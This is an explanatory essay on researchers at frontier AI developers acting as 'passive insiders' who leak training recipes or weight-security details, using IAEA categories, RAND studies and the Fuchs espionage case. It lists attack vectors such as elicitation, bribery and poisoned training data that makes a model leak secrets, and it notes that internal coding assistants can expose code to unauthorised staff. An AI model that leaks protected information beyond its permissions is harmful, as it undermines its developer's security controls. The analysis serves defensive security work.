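# AI researchers as passive informants on training secrets and security architecture

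## What a passive insider is, and what an AI researcher could reveal

A passive insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation who knowingly gives information to an adversary but helps in no other way. The term comes from nuclear security, where a typical case would be an employee who tells thieves how a storage site works but does not let them in. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also employ people who could become passive insiders. Researchers are of particular interest because they know much of what makes those systems valuable.

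Ruth and Daniel are hypothetical researchers at one such company. Ruth designs training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. Over several dinners, she tells an outsider how her team orders the stages of training and why an unpublished change to the method made the last run much cheaper. Daniel tests finished models. He tells a different outsider where the company stores the model files, which teams can access them, and who monitors the systems that hold them. Both researchers know that their listeners intend to use the information against the company. Neither researcher copies a file, lends anyone a badge or tampers with an alarm, and none of the company's property goes missing.

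### Weights, algorithmic secrets and security architecture

Ruth and Daniel work for a frontier developer, an organisation that trains frontier models. In a study of how to protect frontier models from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) uses the term for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence when they appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train such models.

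A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. The developer starts with a structure that determines how the computer will combine these numbers, then adjusts them using a very large amount of data until the model performs well. Anyone with the file of trained weights and enough hardware can run the model. A thief could in principle copy that file, which can be very expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

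However, RAND puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and expects them to grow. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. It also means that a passive insider who only talks can reveal information about the weights but cannot pass on the weights themselves. At an ordinary speaking pace of roughly 900 characters a minute, and one byte per character, a single terabyte would take about 2,000 years to read aloud.

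An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "algorithmic insight". One kind is a training recipe, the set of choices by which a developer trains a model (the model's structure, the mix of data, the settings and the order of stages). Ruth gave away part of a recipe. Such secrets can be very small. According to RAND, a model's structure, or architecture, takes up so much less space than the weights that it can leave the company "in the mind of an engineer". Many more people also need to know it, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run efficiently.

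Security architecture, as distinct from model architecture, covers where the weights and other assets are, who can access them, and how the developer guards and monitors them. This is what Daniel described. Several developers publish general security commitments but not the details, and RAND accepts that they have good reason to withhold much of their threat models and security plans.

Research staff encounter all three in their ordinary work. Ruth needs to know the recipe to plan a training run, and she probably also knows which versions failed, because her team tried them. Daniel has to run the weights to measure what a model can do. To do that, he asks for permission and passes through the access controls, and he learns which team administers which system. He sees the defences as a user, so his picture of them is likely to be partial and wrong in places. The people who designed the controls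 know much more.

Someone who works with the weights may still be unable to take them. According to RAND, most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full file, so a developer can place a copy-resistant interface between the staff and the weights. The interface limits what data Daniel can remove, but it does not affect what he remembers.

### How the IAEA defines and sorts insiders

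Nuclear security has established terms for people in Ruth's and Daniel's position. The terms appear in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published in 2020 as No. 8-G (Rev. 1) of its Nuclear Security Series. The guide does not bind states, and the agency presents it as a consensus on good practice among experts from its member states.

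The guide defines an insider as someone with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information who "could commit, or facilitate the commission of" a criminal or intentional unauthorised act. Because of the word "could", the definition covers every employee with access, loyal or not, at any rank. The IAEA wants operators to treat vendors, contractors, first responders and visiting inspectors as potential insider threats too. An authorised remote network connection also counts as access.

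In the 2008 edition of the guide, the IAEA used "insider" only for an adversary with authorised access. The 2020 edition, which replaced it, uses the word more broadly and has a separate term, "insider adversary", for an insider who acts maliciously with awareness, intent and motivation. The agency's full term for a passive insider is therefore "passive insider adversary". The distinction matters for AI developers because nearly everyone who knows their training secrets is an insider in the broad sense, but presumably very few are adversaries.

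The IAEA lists three attributes that give insiders an advantage over outsiders:

- Access is authorised entry to the areas, equipment, computer systems and information that a person needs for the job.
- Authority is the power to carry out operations as part of assigned duties, and sometimes to direct other employees.
- Knowledge is what a person knows of the facility and its systems, from a little to an expert's grasp. It may include knowledge that would help someone to bypass or defeat the protection systems, and knowledge of operating procedures and of how guards would respond.

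An insider can be a threat with only one of the three attributes of access, authority and knowledge. The IAEA's example is a manager at headquarters who can hardly enter the facility but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. A passive insider relies instead on knowledge. Access matters mainly because it is how the person gained that knowledge, and authority may not matter at all. The IAEA observes that the three attributes together let an insider choose the most vulnerable target and the best moment, and an informant can enable somebody else to make that choice.

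The knowledge the guide describes under this heading, of how a site works and how it is protected, is close to Daniel's. Ruth's is different, because knowing a training method does not help anyone get past a guard. The guide comes closest to her kind of knowledge when it remarks that theft targets may include sensitive information as well as nuclear material.

The guide then sorts insiders by what they know and what they are prepared to do. An unwitting insider has no malicious intent and doesn't know that an adversary is exploiting them. The IAEA's example is an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. A researcher who answers a friendly stranger's questions at a conference, without knowing that the stranger is collecting information for an adversary, would also be an unwitting insider. So would Ruth if she had believed her dinners were ordinary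 shop talk, even if she had said exactly the same things.

A passive insider acts with intent, but assists another adversary only "by providing information to be used in performing a malicious act". An active, non-violent insider uses stealth or deceit to carry out the act or make it easier, for instance by stealing material, ignoring an alarm or opening a door. At an AI developer, this would be a researcher who copies the weights. An active, violent insider is also willing to use force against personnel. The IAEA allows that a person may move from non-violent to violent as circumstances change. It also allows that active insiders may supply information, so passive insiders are distinguished by declining to do anything more.

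The IAEA also assumes that a passive insider would probably stop helping if there was a high probability of being identified. The guide makes a similar assumption about active, non-violent insiders, explaining that they might accept the risk of the act being detected but probably not the risk of being identified as the person responsible. If this is right, measures that make it easier to trace a leak to a person should discourage informants even where those measures cannot block the leak.

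It is unclear how reliable this assumption is. The IAEA states it without citing cases or studies. It also appears to be new in the 2020 edition, since in 2008 the IAEA described only non-violent active insiders as unwilling to be identified, and described passive insiders simply as people who limit themselves to providing information. The agency's own list of motives gives some reason for doubt. Someone who talks for money or ego has much to lose from exposure, but the list also includes ideology and coercion, and an informant acting on conviction or under blackmail might continue despite a risk that would stop someone else.

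### What a design basis threat is for

The IAEA says that sorting insiders is "useful for assessment purposes", and the main assessment it means is the design basis threat. This is the official description of the attackers, inside and outside, that a facility's protection system must withstand. The formal definition comes from recommendations that the agency issued in 2011. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI (2026), reports that the IAEA has begun to revise them in response to a shifting threat environment and rapid technological change.

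An operator, the organisation that runs a facility, cannot tell whether its fences, guards and access rules are good enough until someone specifies the threat they must protect against. An armed group with a helper on the staff calls for a different security system from a lone thief with hand tools. In its 2021 companion guide on threat assessment, the IAEA argues that a design basis threat directs money towards specific threats instead of generic ones, gives the regulator a baseline for evaluation, and clarifies the operator's responsibilities. The state takes the main responsibility for protecting against adversaries too capable for any operator to handle.

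Under the IAEA's procedure, government agencies first compile a national threat assessment from intelligence, open sources and past incidents. They screen out adversaries who lack the capability or the motive to cause unacceptable harm, but they should not drop an adversary merely because existing defences would defeat it. They group the characteristics of the remaining adversaries into credible types, adjust the result for cost, caution and other policy considerations, and tailor it to particular facilities. The regulator then passes the resulting design basis threat to the operators. Each operator uses it to develop credible attack scenarios, designs measures that would be effective against them, and describes those measures in a security plan for the regulator to evaluate.

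The IAEA's model design basis threat includes the type of insider as one characteristic of the attack. The model is a table for the state to fill in, with rows that include the number of attackers, their funding, their weapons and "insider support". In that last row, the state enters active or passive, and violent or non-violent. Attackers with a passive helper know the layout and the routine but still face working locks and alarms, while an active helper may have switched off an alarm. A protection system could stop one group and fail against the other, so if a design basis threat mentioned only "an insider", the operator would not know which test the system has to pass.

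The IAEA also advises states to protect the design basis threat as sensitive information. This is sensible because anyone who learns which attacks a facility has prepared for can infer which ones it has not. An employee who described the document to an outsider would be a fairly pure example of a passive insider.

Binding US regulation includes the passive role. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to organisations licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of civilian nuclear power and materials. The NRC says that the section has included design basis threats since 1979, and that licensees must be able to defend against them "with high assurance".

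The section describes an external attack by violent assault, stealth or deception, and lists what the attackers bring: training, weapons, equipment, vehicles, and "knowledgeable inside assistance". An active helper might let the attackers in and out, knock out alarms and communications, or join in the violence, while a passive one might only supply information. The rule also allows for a helper who does both. The same wording appears twice in the Code of Federal Regulations, for sabotage that would release radiation and for theft of significant quantities of weapon-usable material.

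The rule's only example of passive help is "provide information," without specifying what information. More importantly, it lists the passive helper as an attribute of an outside force, alongside the force's weapons and vehicles. A separate entry reads only "an internal threat" and does not divide insiders into active and passive. As worded, the rule therefore describes passive help only as a contribution to an attack that other people carry out.

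### Three questions about the researcher as informant

The idea of a passive insider was developed for reactors and fuel stores. Whether it is useful to a frontier AI developer depends partly on what a researcher can convey by talking, since some skills are hard to put into words and a listener may lack the means to use what they hear. It also depends on how much harm such talk does compared with theft of the weights, which would give the thief a working model at once.

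The third is whether the nuclear category fits. The IAEA's passive insider supplies information for use in a further malicious act. Daniel fits this definition if his listener later tries to steal the weights. Ruth may not fit it, because her listener may be able to train a model with what she told him, without attacking anything.

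## What researchers know about training, and how it reaches an outsider

Ruth's employer would struggle to list everything she could give away. The company knows the size and location of the file that holds the weights, but what Ruth knows about training also exists in code, design documents, chat messages and records of abandoned experiments, and her colleagues remember much of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose study RAND published in July 2026, offer what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting this kind of knowledge. They write mainly about defence, but they first had to work out what counts as a secret, what makes it leak and who might take it out of the company.

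### Three kinds of algorithmic secret

The study defines an algorithmic secret as any know-how, whether an idea or a working implementation, that could meaningfully speed up another developer's progress, such as a new way of cleaning data. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and computing hardware. It also excludes public knowledge, unless a developer has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic secrets into three categories, roughly by when a developer uses them.

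Training-time secrets concern what a developer trains and how, including the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts the weights and the preparation of the data. One of the study's examples is a result published in 2022, often named after the Chinchilla model, about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between making a model larger and training it on more data. The result moved common practice towards more data, because many models had been too large for the amount of data they learned from. A researcher who knew this before publication could have passed on the main point in one sentence.

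Post-training secrets improve a model after its main training run, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known post-training method, which developers use to make language models more helpful and better at following instructions. People first compare the model's answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the original model further to produce answers the second model scores highly. This outline is short, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that post-training methods frequently combine a recipe with a supply of human or machine feedback, and with the tools and routines that make the process repeatable. An informant would need much longer to describe all of that.

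Inference means running a trained model, and inference secrets help the model run faster or more cheaply, or give better answers. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and a large model checks them together. This saves time because the large model can accept several pieces of text in one check, instead of writing them one at a time. An engineer could explain the principle in a couple of minutes.

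The study's categories overlap. It lists chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, under both post-training and inference. It lists distillation, using a large model to train a smaller one, under inference in one chapter and under training in an appendix. This matters little for informants, since a researcher's knowledge is unlikely to be limited to one category.

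A more serious limitation is that all the examples are published techniques, as they have to be in a public report. Many are also famous, and ideas that are easy to state may be more likely to become famous. Developers' current secrets could be longer and messier.

### What makes a secret easy to pass on

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how exposed a secret is: its size, the number of people with access to it, the medium in which it exists, and how much of it outsiders can observe.

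A tuning trick may take a few sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Reading aloud a pipeline of 30,000 lines, at 40 characters a line and 900 characters a minute, would take about 22 hours. That is possible, but almost nobody could remember the code word for word. An informant who only talks could therefore explain how the pipeline works, but the listener would still have to write the code.

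Everyone who needs a secret for their job could also reveal it. A small research team can keep some secrets to itself, but many techniques are useless until engineers and other staff apply them. A developer may therefore have to share its most useful ideas most widely. Internal AI tools can expose secrets to still more people. A coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase might reveal one team's method to someone on another team who isn't permitted to open the files. Security practitioners at frontier developers told RAND that they are increasingly worried about this.

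How someone could steal a secret depends on where it is kept. The same training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in the minds of its developers, so a thief could copy the code, take the document or ask a researcher. A current employee can also look up forgotten details, while a former employee stops learning about the work on the day they leave.

Outsiders can sometimes infer a secret from a product. For example, when developers began to release models that reason at length before they answer, competitors could see the general idea and try to build their own. But a subtle change to the training process may leave no visible trace. An informant is most useful for secrets like this, because the recipient has few other ways to learn them.

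Developers need to protect more than large files, because a valuable secret can be small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The mechanism lets a model weigh how strongly each part of a text bears on every other part. Participants in RAND's workshop said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

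This seems right about size, but it is less clear that the listener would have known what they had heard. The transformer's importance is obvious now, but someone who overheard the idea a few months before it was published in 2017 would have had to pick it out from many others that turned out not to matter. An insider can solve this problem by telling the listener which of the team's ideas worked.

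### Knowing what failed

Ruth can also describe the experiments that did not work. The RAND study mentions this kind of knowledge only briefly, in the list of labels its team used to analyse what experts said. The definition of one label, for insights as ideas, includes the importance of knowing what does not work and the observation that people can share an insight in a 30-minute call.

Learning which changes to a training method failed can save an outsider experiments. Suppose there are 20 plausible changes, exactly one works, and all are equally expensive to test. Someone who tests them in random order will need 10.5 experiments on average to find the one that works. If an informant rules out ten of the failures without revealing which change works, the average falls to 5.5.

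The saving could be large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computation for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Analysts they cite put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The gap between the two figures suggests that the final run is a small part of the expense, but it does not measure the cost of failed experiments, because the hardware presumably had many other uses.

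Failures are also harder to observe than successes, because they leave nothing in the finished product. A researcher may not think of a dead end as a secret, and may talk about it more freely than about a method that worked. But a change that failed on a small model, or with one team's data, might succeed elsewhere, so a recipient who trusts the informant's list of failures could discard a good idea.

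### Comparing a conversation with a weight file

The estimate that reading a terabyte aloud would take 2,000 years counts every spoken letter as a full byte. Letters in ordinary speech are too predictable to carry that much information, so dictating the weights would take even longer. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated that human languages convey about 39 bits a second on average, where a bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The 17 languages they studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French national research organisation CNRS. Speech rates also differ, but multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives nearly the same result for every language.

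At 39 bits a second, a 30-minute call carries about 70,000 bits, or roughly 9 kilobytes. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each stored as one byte, take up 8 trillion bits. Dictating them at the same rate would take about 6,500 years without a break.

Casual conversation may carry even less. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to measure how much information each word adds in recorded English conversations, and estimated a rate of about 13 bits a second. They attribute the difference to context, since a listener who has followed the conversation can often predict the next word. At this rate, a 30-minute call carries about 3 kilobytes, and dictating the weights would take some 19,000 years. They stress that their figure is an average for unstructured conversation, not a limit on speech, so a researcher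 giving a careful explanation might convey more per second. On either estimate, the weight file holds more than a hundred million times as much information as the call.

Nine kilobytes can tell an expert a lot, because the informant can leave out what the expert already knows. Suppose the expert is considering 32 published techniques that all seem equally promising. Learning which one works takes only five bits, because five yes-or-no answers can single out one option from 32. The informant will use more than five bits, since people speak in sentences and may need to add some explanation. Still, a training recipe consists largely of choices like this, and a half-hour call has room for a great many of them. The calculation does not account for whether the expert understands the answers.

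The same difference in size explains why limits on outbound data can protect weights but not a recipe. Suppose a developer allows no more than one gigabyte a day to leave the servers that hold its weights. A thief would need 1,000 days to extract a one-terabyte file, which gives the security team a long time to notice. A nine-kilobyte recipe would use less than one second's share of the daily allowance. A limit tight enough to stop the recipe would also stop almost every email, and it still wouldn't cover what Ruth says over dinner, because that does not pass through the company's network.

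Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that other narrow channels, such as a visible screen, an overheard meeting or the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, are too slow to carry a full set of weights. In an attack on weights, they are useful mainly for intermediate steps, such as obtaining a password. But an overheard meeting may be enough to reveal an entire algorithmic secret.

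### Willing informants, elicitation and assembled fragments

The RAND study lists attack vectors, the methods an adversary could use to obtain a secret. Most willing informants like Ruth would come under bribes and cooperation, which covers people who act for money, as a favour, out of resentment or out of conviction, but the study has no single entry for them all. Extortion is a separate vector, and so is placing an adversary's own agent among a company's job candidates. The study treats an insider's disclosure as unauthorised even when that person is allowed to see the secret.

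All these people are passive insiders in the nuclear security sense, as long as they only talk. That includes someone who talks under threat, since the IAEA lists coercion as a motive.

Elicitation means drawing sensitive information out of someone through conversation that seems innocent. The employee does not know an adversary is involved, and so is an unwitting insider rather than a passive one. It can happen in person or online, for instance in technical forums and chat groups. It may also take place within an apparently legitimate professional relationship, and the study warns of fake research collaborations, fictitious academic institutions and front companies.

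AI researchers may be particularly susceptible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that the field values open discussion, and that conferences, poster sessions and dinners give people natural opportunities to ask technical questions. Researchers may also be unsure which details their employer considers secret and which it would be willing to publish. Even one who would refuse any bribe could give away an important detail because it did not seem important.

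Some disclosures happen without an adversary in the conversation. A conference speaker might reveal a sensitive detail, and someone in the audience or watching the recording a year later might recognise its value. The study counts such inadvertent leaks among the major risks. The nuclear categories fit these leaks poorly, because even an unwitting insider is someone an adversary is exploiting.

A person can also move from one category to another. Ruth might answer innocent-seeming questions for a month, then realise what the listener wants and keep answering. She would be unwitting until she realised and passive afterwards. An investigator who knew only what she had said could not tell which she was.

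Finally, a recipient may assemble a secret from several people. One researcher mentions the mix of data, a colleague explains the order of the training stages, and someone from another team complains about a setting that ruined a run. Each may think the remark harmless because none of them has revealed the whole secret. The RAND study does not list this as a separate vector, though it says that real attackers typically combine several methods. The study's main defence, compartmentalisation (dividing information so that no one person holds enough to do serious harm), would force a recipient to find more sources but would not prevent the recipient from combining what they said.

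The nuclear categories describe individuals, so they cannot classify a secret assembled from several people's disclosures. A contributor who knew what the information was for would be a passive insider. The others would be unwitting, and whoever puts the pieces together need not be an insider. A developer that looks only for people who have given away something important could therefore miss the leak.

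Former employees may pass on what they remember for ideological reasons, to advance a career at a competitor, or because they do not realise that it is proprietary. The IAEA's definition of an insider requires authorised access, which a former employee no longer has. Read literally, it would cover a researcher who deliberately gives away a training recipe before resigning, but not one who does so afterwards.

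### How strong the evidence is

The view that people are the main source of leaks rests largely on expert judgement. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended in person and ten contributed to separately. Participants rated on worksheets how feasible each attack vector was and how well different security measures would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, reviewed selected literature and collected comments on a draft. RAND says all its research reports undergo peer review.

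This work produced a list of 44 vectors in nine categories. Thirty-eight of them come from RAND's 2024 study of weights. The six new ones are:

- elicitation
- disclosure by former employees
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside a building
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that later causes a model to leak secrets.

All of these except the poisoned data exploit what people say, remember or leave in view. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, and a vector could be included if it seemed feasible, even without a known case.

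Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, the collection of information through people, as the highest-priority threat. They also judged that even the weakest class of attacker, which RAND defines as roughly one person with limited expertise, several days and a budget of up to $1,000, could exploit former employees. They said such an attacker could also exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software from suppliers. An amateur therefore has other routes besides conversation, and some may be easier.

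The choice of experts limits what the ranking can show. The study's table of expertise lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety, compared with four under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human intelligence attacks. The table may understate the group's experience with AI, because its entries add up to exactly 20 even though some participants had more than one area of expertise. Security specialists are well placed to judge how an adversary might approach an employee, but less obviously qualified to judge how much of a training method a researcher could explain in half an hour.

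Participants' backgrounds also seem to have affected some answers. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered advanced physical security essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the cost. A different mix of participants might also have ranked the threats differently, although the study reports overwhelming agreement that insiders and human intelligence are primary risks.

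The ratings are based on participants' yes-or-no judgements of whether each vector was feasible, which RAND combined and converted to a scale from 1 to 5. A high score presumably means that many experts thought an attack could work. It does not show how often anyone tries the attack or how often it succeeds. The study refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation and does not contain them, so readers cannot check how far human intelligence was ahead of the other threats.

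Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite incidents for many of their vectors, but none of their cases for elicitation, former employees, bribery or cooperation shows an algorithmic secret leaving an AI developer by talk alone. For elicitation, they cite a 2025 training document from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency but no actual case. For former employees, they cite a US indictment from February 2025, which alleges that a Chinese national working for a major technology company uploaded files of proprietary technical information and left to start a company. Their examples of bribery and cooperation are the American spies Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, and US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China.

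This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare. Uploading files can leave records that investigators can find and prosecutors can use in court, while a private conversation may leave none. Cases of copying should therefore come to light more often than cases of talking, even if talking is more common.

The RAND study also gives no estimate of how often outsiders approach AI staff. An older article in the Washington Times (2024) offers anecdotes from the heads of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies and had investigated security at leading AI developers in coordination with the State Department. One of them, Edouard Harris, claimed that other parties were stealing American AI developers' work "on a routine basis". The article gives no evidence for this and does not specify whether the alleged thieves relied on employees, hacking or both. The State Department said that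 Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

One of the anecdotes shows how difficult such theft would be to measure. According to Harris, a security official at one developer dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no models resembling the developer's work had appeared in China. Gladstone's team reasonably replied that a thief has no need to reveal what was stolen. Theft of training secrets is even harder to measure, because if a similar method did appear elsewhere, another team might have discovered it independently.

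How Gladstone gathered its material is arguably better evidence than the claim about routine theft. The firm learned about weak security practices by talking to insiders, and to protect them it declined to name the developers they worked for. The insiders described their employers' security to outsiders, which is the kind of information Daniel gave away, although they were not helping an adversary and some may have had permission to speak.

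## Whether the recipient can use what a researcher describes

Ruth's listener leaves the last dinner knowing how her team orders the stages of training. To use this to train a better model, the listener's own team must write the code, choose many settings and recognise when a run is going wrong. Ruth will not have described how to do all of that, because she forgot to mention some of it and may be unable to explain other parts.

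Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who study technology at the University of Edinburgh. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can pass it on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what practitioners know but nobody has put into words, whether or not anyone could.

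What an informant can pass on depends heavily on whether the knowledge can be put into words. If Ruth's team always restarts a failed run in a certain way and has never written this down, she can still explain it if asked. If she can tell from a graph that a run is about to fail but doesn't know how, asking her will not help much.

### What an informant can add to a stolen document

A document covers only the questions its author thought of. The British sociologist Harry Collins saw this in the early 1970s, when several laboratories were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported finding nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had been in contact, often over a long period, with someone who had already built one. Help from a middleman who had never built one was not enough.

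On this evidence, Ruth is more useful to the recipient than a stolen design document, because she has run the training herself. But an intelligence officer who takes notes at dinner and passes them to a laboratory is the kind of middleman Collins described. A few dinners may also not be enough time for her to explain what she knows.

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, found something similar with software when he tried to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code (Raff 2019, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*). He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) met that standard. He then tested whether 26 features of the papers and their authors were linked to success. One of the strongest links was with whether any author had answered his emails. If replies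 were unrelated to success, a link this strong would arise by chance less than once in ten million times.

Replies may not have caused the successes. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers, or have more confidence in their results. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) summarises another study, which found a smaller difference. Researchers in that study tried to re-run other people's code, and succeeded in 32.3% of attempts when they had little time and could not contact the author. They succeeded in 48.3% with ample time, and in 54.0% with ample time and an author to consult. Time appears to have helped more than the author. However, these researchers already had the code, where they could find much of what they would otherwise have had to ask its author. Ruth's listener has no code and is closer to Raff's position.

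### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

The best-documented precedent is the leak from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The most important informant was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had taken refuge in Britain. He began passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while working on the British bomb project, and continued after moving to the United States. From August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a written description of the plutonium bomb that included its main dimensions.

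Theodore Hall, a physicist who had joined Los Alamos at 18, separately described the same type of bomb. As far as historians know, neither man stole nuclear material or helped anyone break in. In the IAEA's terms, both were passive insiders.

The Soviet side could also ask questions. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, read the intelligence reports and listed the points on which he wanted more information. The questions and answers passed slowly through intelligence officers and couriers who were not weapons physicists. But Kurchatov, unlike Collins's middlemen, was an expert.

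The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were already developing a lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, but Lavrenty Beria, the security chief in charge of the project, preferred the design that had already worked. He also distrusted the intelligence, so Soviet scientists had to check it with their own calculations and experiments, which used up some of the time that Fuchs had saved them.

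Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary. In *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put it at 18 months or more for Fuchs and three other spies combined. Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that it saved roughly two to three years. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, in *Venona* (1999), conclude that espionage brought the bomb forward by years and made it cheaper, but they don't settle on a figure. Nobody can check these estimates, because each depends on what would have happened if the spies had kept quiet.

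The supply of material may also have mattered more than the bomb's design. Holloway stresses that the supply of uranium limited the speed of the Soviet project. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945. Its teams then seized about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov reckoned saved about a year. The reactor that produced the plutonium did not start until June 1948, and there was not enough plutonium for a bomb until 1949, so a design finished in 1947 would have gone unused for two years.

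The espionage was still useful, because the informants also reported on ways to produce the material. Intelligence from Britain drew Kurchatov's attention to plutonium in early 1943, when he could still consider it in choosing which kinds of plant to pursue. Although that hint fits into a sentence, it may have been worth more than the bomb's dimensions.

Computing power and data limit an AI developer in a similar way. A recipient who lacks them gains little from Ruth's recipe, however well she explains it.

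### Tacit knowledge in weapons and in code

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argue that if all design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Even with access to the documents, a later team would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

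Part of their evidence is that the Soviet and British programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though they started out knowing that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project took about three years from 1942. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, even with Fuchs's description. Britain took almost six, from a government decision in January 1947 to a test in October 1952, although it could draw on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs.

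These dates are weak evidence about skill, because a programme can be slow for many other reasons. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists some of what a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, scientists, processing plants, money and somewhere to test the device. He calls the list incomplete. Waiting for a processing plant would delay a first test, just as waiting for designers to learn their craft would.

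An experiment in the 1960s challenges this more directly. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose them because they knew nothing about the subject. They produced a credible design in about three years, with no one to teach them the craft.

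But they only had to produce a design on paper, which probably requires less tacit knowledge than building a bomb. And when they described a test they wanted to run, Livermore staff told them what the result would be, which a library could not have done. The experiment therefore suggests that capable people can do without an experienced designer if they can find out whether their ideas work.

AI researchers can usually find this out much faster than bomb designers. A nuclear test takes months to prepare, while a small training run can reveal a mistake within minutes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to measure how much this feedback is worth. They borrow three categories of tacit knowledge from Collins:

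- Relational knowledge is what authors leave out because they expect readers to know the related work.
- Somatic knowledge comes from a practitioner's own experience and is difficult to explain.
- Collective knowledge consists of the shared habits of a research community.

Li and colleagues then built an AI agent that writes and runs code over many steps to rebuild methods from published papers. It studies the code of related papers, runs and corrects its own code, and looks for practices that recur across groups of papers. On 40 recent papers, its results differed from those of the official code by about 10% on average, compared with about 35% for the best earlier system.

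Running the code mattered most. When Li and colleagues removed that step, the average difference rose from about 11% to 50% for recommendation systems, and from 10% to 52% for forecasting and other time-series work. They treat what the agent recovers by running code as somatic knowledge. That seems generous, because a program that crashes counts as a 100% difference, so some of the effect must come from fixing ordinary bugs.

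Ruth can supply relational knowledge by answering questions. A recipient who already works in the field shares much of the collective knowledge and can recover some of the rest by running experiments. But few teams can afford to use trial and error to learn about problems that appear only in training runs costing millions of dollars, so Ruth's memory of past runs would be hardest to replace for those problems.

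### From o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that produce good results. It also revealed that performance improved with more of this training and with more time on each question. The announcement included a few samples of the model's reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose the details of the training method or the data, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

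DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and published the finished R1 after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

DeepSeek also explained how it did this. In a first experiment, it took an existing language model, set it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. It gave the model no worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. To make R1, DeepSeek added more stages, starting with a small set of worked examples.

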